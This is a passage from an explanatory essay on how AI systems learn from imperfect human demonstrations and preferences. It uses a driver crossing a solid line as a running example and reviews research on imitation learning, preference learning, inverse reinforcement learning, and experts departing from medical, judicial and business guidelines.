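Suppose there are five levers, the expert pulls the correct one 90% of the time and each wrong one 2.5% of the time, and 20% of signals are false. The learner pulls a lever at random and receives the signal for "wrong". The odds that this lever is correct, compared with any one of the others, should fall to 1 to 4. But the off-policy formula also multiplies these odds by 36, because experts pull the correct lever 36 times as often as a given wrong one, giving 9 to 1. The learner now assigns a 69% probability to the lever being correct, when it should assign 6%. If it pulls the lever again and gets the same signal, it becomes even more confident that the lever is correct.

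In the experiments, an off-policy learner could keep pulling the first lever it chose for 2,000 steps and be right only one time in five. Small changes in the error rates determined success or failure. On-policy methods let the learner act and then correct it in the situations its own actions lead to, for example by asking an expert what to do there. One such method matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information.

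According to Swamy and colleagues, earlier researchers had seen automated cars repeat their last steering, braking or acceleration in the same way. A related mistake could happen at a solid line. Suppose drivers always brake before they cross the line to pass a van, and the log records braking but not vans. A clone learns that braking comes before crossing. If it then brakes for a pothole on a clear road, its own braking may lead it to cross the line. An on-policy learner would make this mistake in training, where an expert could correct it.

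The theory assumes that the history eventually reveals the context and that the learner can recover from early mistakes. Under these conditions, an on-policy learner can match the expert's average reward in the long run, while the guarantee for off-policy methods adds up every error from the start. Swamy and colleagues also trained simulated running robots whose target speed only the expert could see. Behavior cloning performed worse when it was given the last five time steps, while an on-policy method did not decline sharply.

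Past experience doesn't help if the context changes before the learner can use what it has learned. *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two options whose values swap at random in every episode. Any learner that cannot see the swap chooses wrongly half the time, however long it practices. For contexts that stay fixed, the paper's method uses the demonstrations to estimate which contexts are likely, then learns from rewards by trial and error. A car trained this way would limit its trials to crossing and waiting, as drivers do, but it would still have to try crossing.

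Balazadeh and colleagues also suggest using the entropy of the experts' actions, a measure of how unpredictable they are, to judge how much unrecorded factors matter. Entropy would be a poor indicator of this when departures are rare. A 5% crossing rate has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split, even though 45 of the 50 crossings in this log had a hidden reason.

### Reasons the expert knew and disturbances nobody knew

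A gust of wind can push a car over the line, and in a log of lane positions the result looks like a decision to cross. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate such disturbances from the expert's private knowledge. Their example is airline pricing, where experts know about seasonal demand that the data omit, while fluctuating costs that the experts do not know also alter the recorded prices. They write the recorded action at time $t$ as

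$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u_t^o) + u_t^\varepsilon$$

where $s_t$ is the recorded situation, $u_t^o$ is what only the expert could see and $u_t^\varepsilon$ is the disturbance. The learner should follow the first hidden factor as far as the history reveals it, and should not copy the second.

Cloning from the full history $h_t$ mixes the two, because a disturbance that lasts for several steps affects both the recent history and the current action. Shao and colleagues assume that disturbances at least $k$ steps apart are independent. They then look for a policy $\pi_h$ whose errors average zero given only the older history:

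$$\mathbb{E}\left[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\right] = 0$$

The older history can still contain information about what the expert knew, but none about the current disturbance. Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument. Unlike the on-policy methods, this approach doesn't need an expert to answer questions during training.

In a simulated pricing task and three robot tasks, the method came closer to the expert than competing methods. Behavior cloning did little better than a random policy in the pricing task, with or without the history. But when pricing disturbances lasted 20 steps, the new method did only about as well as one that ignored the expert's private knowledge, because history that old was little help in inferring current demand. The paper's bound on the gap between expert and learner also includes a term for whatever can't be inferred from the history, and better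 training does not shrink it. The method still could not account for a van that leaves no trace in the log. Shao and colleagues warn that the method's assumption that disturbances simply add to the action often fails, especially in healthcare. That assumption also fits steering angles better than a yes-or-no decision to cross.

Another option is to remove the expert's advantage when collecting the data. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti et al., 2025), people guided a robot arm to insert pegs into matching holes, but some of them couldn't see the shape of the hole. They had to explore, and from their demonstrations the robot learned a way of searching that also worked on new shapes. After training on two shapes, it succeeded with two unfamiliar ones in 100% and 96% of trials, compared with 20% and 17% after ordinary demonstrations. The robot always saw the full image,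 so the experiment tested generalization rather than missing data. Using this method on the road would mean hiding vans from drivers. Their demonstrations might teach a car to probe carefully, but would no longer show when a van justifies crossing.

### Comparisons that leave out the reason

In preference learning, an annotator may have context that the model doesn't receive. For example, the annotator may watch a video that shows the van, while the scoring model receives only the car's movements. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the model's input, including who the annotator is and what instructions they received.

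If $u(a,z)$ is the value of option $a$ in hidden context $z$, and there are no ties, the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$ is the probability that $u(a,z) > u(b,z)$. Call this share $p(a,b)$. The Borda count of an option, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule, is its average share of wins against the set $A$ of all options:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard Bradley–Terry training ranks options by this count. That is, the learned score satisfies $\hat{u}(a) > \hat{u}(b)$ exactly when $BC(a) > BC(b)$. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give each option any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives a short explanation. Training settles on scores whose predicted win rates equal the real ones on average:

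$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} \sigma\left(\hat{u}(a) - \hat{u}(b)\right) = BC(a)$$

The left side rises with $\hat{u}(a)$, so an option that wins more often must get a higher score. The Borda count therefore favors options that many people find acceptable over options that a few people need badly.

Justified departures are often of the second kind. Suppose crossing is 100 units better than staying in 5% of situations and 1 unit worse in the rest. Its average advantage is

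$$0.05 \times 100 - 0.95 \times 1 = 4.05$$

But crossing loses 95% of the comparisons, so the model ranks it lower. The fitted difference in score is $\log(0.05/0.95) = -2.94$, equal to the penalty inferred earlier from the full log. This difference would be the same however much better crossing were at the vans, because each comparison records only which option won. If annotators made Bradley–Terry errors within each situation, they would often pick the worse option when the two were close in value. Crossing would then win about 31% of the time, but it would still rank lower.

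Siththaranjan and colleagues make the same point with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which greatly harms the few who need them.

No algorithm can always recover the correct ranking from such comparisons. If crossing were only 10 units better at the vans, annotators would still prefer it in exactly 5% of comparisons, but its average advantage would be $-0.45$. The two cases produce identical data but require opposite rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a related result, that a learner cannot rank options by their average reward across different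 types of annotators without information about who made each judgment. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case in which the strategy with the highest total value is never the best on any single question and therefore loses the Borda count.

Ordinary annotator error is much less harmful. If errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, the learned ranking agrees with the average values under mild conditions.

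Even a correct average would not produce good driving, though. The table compares three policies with never crossing:

| Policy | Average gain per approach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Never cross, as the Borda ranking recommends | 0 | Noise |
| Always cross, as the average values recommend | 4.05 | Bias |
| Cross only where crossing is better | 5 | Signal |

A learner that cannot see the context has to choose between the first two options. If it averages the values correctly, it gets most of the possible gain, but only by crossing whenever the road is clear.

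### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to detect that context is missing. Their distributional preference learning gives each option a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, each option has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model predicts

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

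where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. In both, a wide spread is a sign that something outside the data affects people's judgments, and it does not disappear as the data grow.

The first test of the method used artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's value equaled its number. From 0.8 upward, a hidden coin toss either doubled the value or reduced it to zero. Standard training followed the Borda count instead of the average value, while the new method correctly estimated a wide spread of values from 0.8 upward.

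They then used a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the data and the more harmless one in the other half, but the models were not told which criterion applied. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores the visible text explained. In the version with means and standard deviations, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the missing instruction.

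Mixing the two kinds of judgment also made the scoring model easier to fool. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The distributional models did so 31% and 32% of the time when they ranked answers by average score. Those rates fell to 20% and 13% only when the researchers ranked each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, which penalizes disputed answers. Accuracy on helpfulness was then about two percentage points lower than the standard model's.

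That kind of caution is less suitable for justified departures. A cautious system never crosses if the model attributes the disagreement to crossing, because the lowest plausible score for crossing is then poor. It may cross everywhere if the model instead attributes the disagreement to waiting, which is very bad behind a van and fine elsewhere. Comparisons between only these two options cannot show which has the wider spread, because the formula depends only on their combined spread.

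The method is more useful for finding cases that a person should examine, as Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend. But disagreement is not always evidence of a hidden reason. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes lasting hidden differences from disagreement that arises when annotators have to pick a winner without a clear preference. If 5% of annotators choose the clip in which the driver crosses, some may have known about a van and others may have been guessing. Asking them to write down their reasons is one way to find out.

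## Whether demonstrations alone can separate a good departure from a mistake

Suppose the log now records everything the drivers could see, including the vans. The learner can tell exactly when drivers cross the line, but it still has to work out whether they should have. Crossing at a van could be a sensible choice by a driver who wants to get past, or a mistake by one who would rather have kept to the line.

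### One policy, four explanations

Take a driver who always crosses at vans and never crosses on a clear road. The learner has two unknowns, what the driver values and how well the driver acts on those values. At least four combinations fit:

| What the driver values | How the driver chooses | What a system with those values does |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past a van, and otherwise keeping to the line | Takes the better action | Crosses only at vans |
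| Keeping to the line everywhere | Takes the better action, but swerves at obstacles | Never crosses |
| Waiting at vans, and crossing on clear roads | Always takes the worse action | Crosses only on clear roads |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit | Has no preference |

The first driver values speed and is competent, while the second values the rule but breaks it by mistake. Their recorded drives are identical, but a system that acts on the inferred values would treat the crossings as signal in the first case and as noise in the second. In the third case, it would cross exactly where the driver never does. The log doesn't rule out this third explanation, though hardly anyone would take it seriously.

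### Why simplicity does not help

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the problem is general. It represents a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the same policy. More data does not help, since the argument assumes that the learner knows the policy perfectly. Watching the person do other tasks need not help either.

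The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Applying a planner to its reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three useless pairs come close to this minimum:

- a planner that always outputs the observed policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
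- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of the previous reward.

The second pair in effect turns IRL back into behavior cloning. Every crossing in the log, including the 5 on the clear road, counts as correct because a driver made it.

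Simplicity also can't tell a reward from its opposite. For any planner $p$, define a reversed planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so the reversed planner with the negated reward fits the behavior just as well, and two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program.

These results depend on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the right pair has a very short name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a reasonable language, in which the conversions above take little code. They also argue, but do not prove, that any sensible account of a person's values and flaws is more complex than the useless pairs. It would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their claim is plausible for a whole person but less so for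 a narrow task. The sensible explanation of the driver at the van is short, although its negation is about as short.

People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about values and rationality that they did not get from observation. One such assumption is noisy rationality, the assumption that people are more likely to take better actions. It excludes the driver who always takes the worse action. It also excludes the driver who swerves at every obstacle, because it doesn't allow for a mistake that people make more often than not. Under this assumption, 45 crossings at 50 vans imply that crossing was worth more than waiting, but that inference may fail if the assumption is wrong.

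### A slightly wrong model of the driver

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies an algorithm that assumes one model of behavior while the person follows another. It measures the resulting error as the distance between the inferred reward and the true one. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are nearly unrelated.

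Estimating a policy from a limited log introduces small errors. A learning algorithm can withstand them only if its model always links very different rewards to clearly different policies. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model does this, and noisy rationality is continuous. For example, let $\beta$ be 1 and compare a reward that makes crossing better by 0.01 with one that makes it worse by 0.01. The best action is different under each reward, but the predicted crossing rates are 50.25% and 49.75%, so an error of half a percentage point could lead the learner to the wrong reward. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size does not solve the problem, because a large reward can consist mostly of gains and losses that cancel out, leaving only a small difference in value between policies.

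This is a worst case, and the drivers at the van are far from it. Lowering their crossing rate from 90% to 89.5% changes the log-odds only from 2.20 to 2.14, so the learner still infers that crossing is clearly better. On the clear road, though, subtracting half a percentage point from the crossing rate raises the inferred penalty from 5.24 to about 8.2. When people's choices are this lopsided, a small error is unlikely to reverse the learner's conclusion about the rule, but it can badly distort the estimate of how much the rule is worth.

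Errors about how people weigh the future can be more serious. In most models, a reward that arrives one step later counts for $\gamma$ times as much, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose a detour takes two steps, and compare some reward function with a version that pays 90 more for the first step and 100 less for the second. For a driver with $\gamma = 0.9$ the changes cancel:

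$$90 - 0.9 \times 100 = 0$$

The driver's behavior therefore cannot show which version is right. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the changes leave a loss of 5, nearly as much as the whole penalty for crossing the line. Larger changes would leave a larger loss, so a close guess at the discount factor does not prevent a large error. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in $\gamma$, however small, can produce a reward about as far from the truth as an unrelated one. The same is true of a slightly wrong model of how actions affect the world. In one of their examples, two rewards are identical on a slippery grid, where moves can slide diagonally, but opposite on a grid where every move goes straight.

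A wrong rationality coefficient $\beta$ is harmless by this measure if a single $\beta$ applies everywhere, because the error only rescales the values. This result would not cover a driver who is attentive on clear roads but panics at vans, which is the kind of lapse a learner could most easily confuse with a justified departure.

Designers may avoid some of these failures by considering fewer possible rewards. For example, the model with one penalty and one relief for vans excludes large amounts that cancel out. But as Skalse and Abate warn, this works only if the true reward is among those that remain.

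### Repeated cases and outcomes

Repetition is good evidence against random lapses. If drivers drifted over the line on 0.5% of approaches regardless of the situation, 50 approaches to vans would usually include no crossings, but the log shows 45. However, repetition doesn't show whether a departure was justified, a popular shortcut, or an error triggered by the situation, such as swerving at every obstacle.

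Outcomes can help a learner identify shortcuts. If drivers who cut a bend collide with oncoming cars more often than drivers who keep to their lane, a learner that counts collisions as bad can rate the habit as worse. But serious harms are usually rare, so this takes a lot of data. Even if all 45 crossings at vans ended safely, the risk of a collision could still be as high as 6% per crossing, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 crossings without a collision. Somebody also has to decide how much crash risk is acceptable to save a given amount of waiting, which is another assumption about values.

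### A limit on how wrong the demonstrators can be

Knowing how skilled the demonstrators are can replace a detailed model of their mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask the designer only for an upper limit $\epsilon_k$ on how much each demonstrator $k$ loses through poor choices. Their method keeps every reward $r$ that satisfies

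$$\max_{d}\, r^\top d - r^\top d_k \le \epsilon_k$$

for every demonstrator. Here $d_k$ records how often demonstrator $k$ takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less, and the maximum runs over the frequencies that any policy could produce. The left side is therefore the gap between the best possible behavior and the demonstrator's. The rewards that pass form the feasible reward set, which can only stay the same or shrink as more demonstrators join.

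The road with the solid line shows how much depends on the limit. Treat the drivers as one demonstrator and each approach as a separate decision, and let every wrong choice lose 1 unit:

| What the drivers value | Wrong choices in 1,000 approaches | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past vans, and otherwise the line | 10 (5 waits at vans, 5 crossings elsewhere) | 0.01 |
| Keeping to the line everywhere | 50 (all the crossings) | 0.05 |
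| Waiting at vans, and crossing on clear roads | 990 | 0.99 |

A limit of 0.02 leaves only the first explanation, but a limit of 0.05 allows both, so the learner again can't tell whether the drivers handled vans competently. Even the stricter limit allows a milder version of the second explanation, in which crossing at a van is wrong but only a third as bad as crossing on a clear road.

Kim and colleagues prove that the method can recover rewards that favor the best behavior even when no demonstrator is close to optimal. The demonstrators must together cover enough situations, and the limits must be tight. Every seriously wrong reward must make at least one demonstrator look worse than their limit allows. But a limit that is too low can exclude the true reward.

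They tested the method on a simulated grid of 20 by 20 squares with 20 portals, which teleport an agent from one square to another. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly best behavior fell short of the optimum under the learned reward, where zero is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method based on noisy rationality, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fitted the average of many poor demonstrations. A portal that only one demonstrator in 20 uses is a fair analogy for a departure that only one expert knows to make, although no rule forbade using the portals.

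A reward that values everything equally always passes, because no choice is wrong under it. To avoid this reward, the method selects the feasible reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy the designer considers much worse. Designers can also add outcome data, namely known performance gaps between demonstrators. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance, but this requires measuring performance independently of the demonstrations.

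### One question to an expert

Earlier methods that estimate skill from the demonstrations often treat poor choices as random. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, allow mistakes to follow a pattern, and report that a single question to an expert can resolve the ambiguity that remains. They assume that every recorded action comes from one of two policies, one optimal and one suboptimal, and that all the demonstrators share both. Demonstrator $i$ differs from the others only in the share $\alpha_i$ of actions that come from the optimal policy:

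$$\rho_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\, \rho^*(s,a) + (1-\alpha_i)\, \rho^{\text{sub}}(s,a)$$

where $\rho_i(s,a)$ is how often action $a$ in situation $s$ occurs in that demonstrator's data, and $\rho^*$ and $\rho^{\text{sub}}$ are the corresponding frequencies for the two policies.

The algorithm is trained to predict which demonstrator produced each action. Because the demonstrators mix the two policies in different proportions, these predictions help identify which policy an action came from. The algorithm alternates between sorting the actions into two groups and re-estimating $\alpha_i$, the share of demonstrator $i$'s actions that belong to the first group. It cannot determine which group is the good one, because swapping the labels and replacing every $\alpha_i$ with $1-\alpha_i$ fits the data equally well. This resembles the ambiguity between a reward and its negative. An expert can resolve it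 by judging one action.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, with six demonstrators supplying 5,000 recorded actions each. When the share of optimal actions ranged from 10% to 90% across demonstrators, the method earned at least twice the reward of every competing method that learned from the same mixed data. It also beat them all when the shares ranged only from 5% to 15%. In these experiments, the researchers used five questions and reversed the labels if most of the answers contradicted them. They tried a single question only on a four-legged robot. When skill varied widely, the robot earned a reward of 5,434 with one question and 6,085 with five. When every demonstrator's skill was low, it earned 5,810 with one and 5,932 with five.

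Asking the expert only one question is riskier when the demonstrators are similar. In the low-skill tests, the initial sorting was only 86% accurate for one of the walking robots. A single action chosen at random would have about a one-in-seven chance of being mislabeled, and the expert's answer would then reverse every label. Taking the majority of five answers would cut that risk to about 2%. The method also assumes that some actions in the data are almost certainly optimal and others almost certainly not. All the demonstrations came from trained agents, with an early version of each agent supplying the poor actions, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about people.

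A single answer is enough because the assumptions have already reduced the possibilities to two, but a driving log contains more than two kinds of behavior. If experienced drivers both pass vans and cut bends more often than novices do, the algorithm may group the two habits together, and an expert who approves of one crossing at a van would unknowingly approve of cutting bends too. Separating the first three explanations of the driver at the van takes at least two questions: whether it was right to cross there, and whether it would have been right on a clear road. Even then, the learner has to assume that the answers are reliable, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values change with something as trivial as question order.

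### Learning rules from other people's reactions

Other people's disapproval can also show which actions break a rule. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models use such disapproval. A model controls a newcomer in a simulated place such as a café, where the other agents follow a hidden rule. The 50 rules are arbitrary, such as moving only on even-numbered turns or leaving only by the left door, so that models can't rely on customs they already know. Any agent that breaks the rule gets a red X that everyone can see. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete new tasks using whatever rule it has inferred.

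| Newcomer | Completed the task without breaking the rule |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% |
| People (best result for each of 25 rules) | 88.0% |

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol when told the rule shows that it had more trouble finding the rule than following it. The human figure uses the best performance on each rule, so it shows only that the tasks are possible.

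The models also inferred rules that did not exist. Li and colleagues split each model's final beliefs into rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them. Of the rules Claude Opus 5 stated, 43% were spurious, meaning the true rule neither contained nor implied them, and another 29% only restated the instructions. In one case, the model correctly described how agents had to queue, but added a required exit route and several forbidden areas. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 34% of the stated rules were correct or partly correct. Spurious rules would be a particular problem in judging departures, because a learner that has inferred a rule nobody follows will mistake ordinary behavior for departures.

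This is only a similar case, because the newcomer could act and receive penalties, and none of the rules had justified exceptions. The models' beliefs improved most after they broke the rule themselves, less after they saw another agent penalized, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol spent 56 steps believing that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. In that time it saw other agents make 173 unpenalized moves that contradicted this belief, but it changed its mind only when it received a penalty itself. A model that learns only from a log of demonstrations receives no penalties of its own, and most of the log is unpunished behavior of the kind that these models largely ignored.

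Training helped only a little when Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions broke the rule. Its success rate on rules not seen in training rose from zero to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

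## How often skilled practitioners are right to break the rules

The road example assumes that 45 of the 50 crossings are justified. The designer of a real system has to estimate that share to help decide whether to keep the departures or filter them out. Researchers have studied what happens when doctors, judges, nurses and merchants set aside a guideline or an algorithm's recommendation. Their findings vary widely, and one team reached nearly opposite conclusions from the same data.

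### The missing comparison

Nobody observes what would have happened if a practitioner who departed from the rule had followed it. Let $D$ be 1 for a departure and 0 for compliance, and let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be the outcomes that the same case would have after each. The obvious estimate compares average outcomes after departures with average outcomes after compliance, but this difference has two parts:

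$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid D=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid D=0] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0) \mid D=1]}_{\text{effect of departing}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid D=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid D=0]}_{\text{difference between the cases}}$$

Practitioners tend to break rules in unusual cases, which can differ greatly from the cases where they follow them. Suppose drivers who cross the line to pass a stopped van lose 20 seconds, while drivers who stay in their lane on a clear road lose none. Comparing the two groups suggests that crossing adds 20 seconds. But drivers who waited behind the van would have lost 600 seconds, so crossing saved 580. The comparison hides this saving because it ignores the 600-second difference between staying in lane behind the van and staying in lane on a clear road.

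Randomly assigning cases to the rule or to the practitioner's judgment makes the second part zero on average. Without random assignment, researchers need a substitute for the missing outcome, and their conclusion can depend on which one they choose.

### Doctors and a stroke guideline

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke about fivefold. The blood thinner warfarin reduces strokes by 68% on average but more than doubles the risk of major bleeding. Researchers developed the CHADS2 score to help doctors decide whom to treat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and age 75 or over, and two points for a previous stroke. Since 2006, medical societies have recommended basing treatment on this score.

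In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022) examined how nearly 5,800 physicians in the US health system for military veterans treated 113,000 newly diagnosed patients between 2002 and 2013. To distinguish deliberate departures from ignorance of the guideline, they searched each physician's notes for the first mention of the score. After that mention, prescriptions fell by 4.9 percentage points among low-scoring patients and rose by 1.6 points among high-scoring ones. But physicians who knew about the score still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases.

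To estimate the missing outcomes, the researchers applied machine learning to data from eight randomized trials. They estimated how much warfarin lowers stroke risk for different kinds of patients, then applied the results to the veterans. By these estimates, physicians chose patients about as well as a random draw. Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest scores would have prevented 14% more strokes for each bleed caused. A better guideline, using everything the trials showed about stroke prevention, would have prevented 22% more.

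This verdict assumes that the physicians knew nothing useful beyond what the trials had measured. The trials did not show which patients warfarin harms most, so the calculation in effect assigned every patient the same added risk of bleeding.

The same team later questioned that treatment of bleeding in *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2025). They estimated that veterans had a 5.0% risk of bleeding without warfarin, compared with 2.7% for the trial patients. Veterans who stood to gain most from warfarin also tended to have a higher risk of bleeding. The researchers therefore compared two assumptions, one that the harm from added bleeding is unrelated to the benefit and the other that the harm is proportional to the patient's existing risk of bleeding.

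An invented pair of patients shows how much this matters. Count a bleed as being as bad as a stroke, and suppose the doctor will treat only one of them:

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in stroke risk, in percentage points | 3 | 5 |
| Bleeding risk without the drug | 2% | 10% |
| Net benefit if the drug adds 3 points of bleeding risk for everyone | 0 | 2 |
| Net benefit if the drug adds half the existing bleeding risk | 2 | 0 |

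A guideline that ranks patients by stroke risk alone would put patient 2 first. A doctor who treats patient 1 instead is wrong under the first assumption and right under the second.

The results for real physicians were just as sensitive to the assumption about harm. None of the physicians outperformed the CHADS2 score when Abaluck and colleagues assumed that harm was unrelated to benefit, but more than 90% did under proportional harm, and the score could then do worse than treating patients at random. The trials cannot confirm proportional harm, though it may seem the more natural assumption because researchers usually describe warfarin as multiplying the risk of bleeding. Across trials, each extra percentage point of bleeding risk was associated with 0.30 points of extra harm (standard error 0.42), so the true relationship could be zero.

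The team also pooled the doctors' decisions into a single ranking of patients, which averages out differences between individual doctors. They concluded that this ranking is imperfect but may be better to follow than existing guidelines. Behavior cloning would learn something similar from the same records. If the team is right, a clone that reproduces doctors' departures from guidelines could treat patients better than a system that applies guidelines strictly.

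### Two sets of rules for the same prescription

Whether a departure looks wise can also depend on which rule the researchers choose. Doctors treating children for depression or anxiety can consult both the approvals of the US drug regulator, the FDA, and the looser guidelines of professional societies. As of March 2022, the FDA had approved only one drug for depression in children, two for depression in teenagers and one for generalized anxiety disorder in children. One reason is that once cheap generic versions of a drug exist, its original maker has little financial incentive to pay for trials in children. A drug that works in children may therefore lack approval because nobody tested it on them.

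Cuddy and Currie (2020), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, followed 45,223 privately insured children for two years after their first insurance claim for mental illness, which came between the ages of 10 and 17. Their 2022 revision sorts drug treatment into FDA-approved, "grey-area" (unapproved but consistent with professional guidelines) and "red-flag" (neither approved nor consistent with guidelines). To estimate how the children would have fared under different treatment, they used differences in local medical customs. Similar children may receive different drugs because of where they live, and this variation does not depend on how ill each child is.

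Red-flag prescribing increased self-harm, emergency room visits and costs. Children who received FDA-approved drugs harmed themselves less at first but had higher mental health costs. Over two years, grey-area prescribing led to the lowest costs and the least use of hospitals and emergency rooms, with no increase in self-harm. Departing from the stricter rule therefore seems to have helped, as long as doctors stayed within the looser one. The evidence that red-flag prescribing does harm is firmer than the evidence for this benefit. The abstract of the published version, Cuddy and Currie's *Rules versus Discretion* (2026), reports only the red-flag result.

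The first version of the study defined red-flag drugs differently. According to NBER's *Treatment That Follows Guidelines Improves Outcomes in Adolescent Mental Illness* (2021), it counted a drug as red-flag if it was either unapproved for the age group or not recommended as a first treatment. By that definition, 46% of the adolescents who received drugs got a red-flag one, and their estimated health costs were more than twice as high as other patients'. A learner whose data mark every unapproved prescription in the same way would average helpful departures with harmful ones, much as a single penalty for crossing a line does.

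Because the study uses local habits, it is better evidence about habitual departures than about carefully reasoned ones. If a doctor picks an unusual drug because of something particular about one child, that decision has almost no effect on the difference between areas.

### Overriding an algorithm

Companies and courts face a similar choice when deciding whether to let people overrule software. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in automated restocking of vending machines, unrestricted overrides let in human bias and noise, while a ban may waste information that only people have. Overruling a recommendation is milder than breaking a binding rule, but it is easier to study because the researcher knows exactly what the algorithm would have done in each case.

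The results least favorable to skilled practitioners concern bail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges in one US city who could overrule an algorithm when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. These decisions are especially hard to assess because a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have behaved well if released. The researchers developed quasi-experimental methods to address this, using variation that resembles random assignment. In general, when courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, the behavior of people released by lenient judges shows how those detained by stricter judges would probably have behaved.

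Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random decisions. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These are percentages of judges, so they do not show what fraction of overrides were right. A judge whose overrides do harm on average may still make many good ones.

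Political pressure can also change how often judges overrule the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same researchers, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and soon returned to normal afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed. Records from the weeks before an election would therefore mislead a learner about when judges think an exception is warranted.

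Merchants at a car-parts retailer also reduced profitability on average when they overrode a data-driven tool, according to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020). They could override the tool because they might know things it did not, and their overrides did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing. This fits the argument from private information, since a tool that relies on past sales has less data on new products.

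Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly assigned analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency to receive cases from either managers or an algorithm. When the algorithm replaced the managers, the share of cases completed on time fell by 5 percentage points. Suggested completion dates, randomized separately, raised it by about 4 points. Random assignment makes the comparison between managers and the algorithm unusually clean, but the experiment tests the managers' judgment as a whole rather than their departures from a stated rule.

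### Workarounds in hospitals

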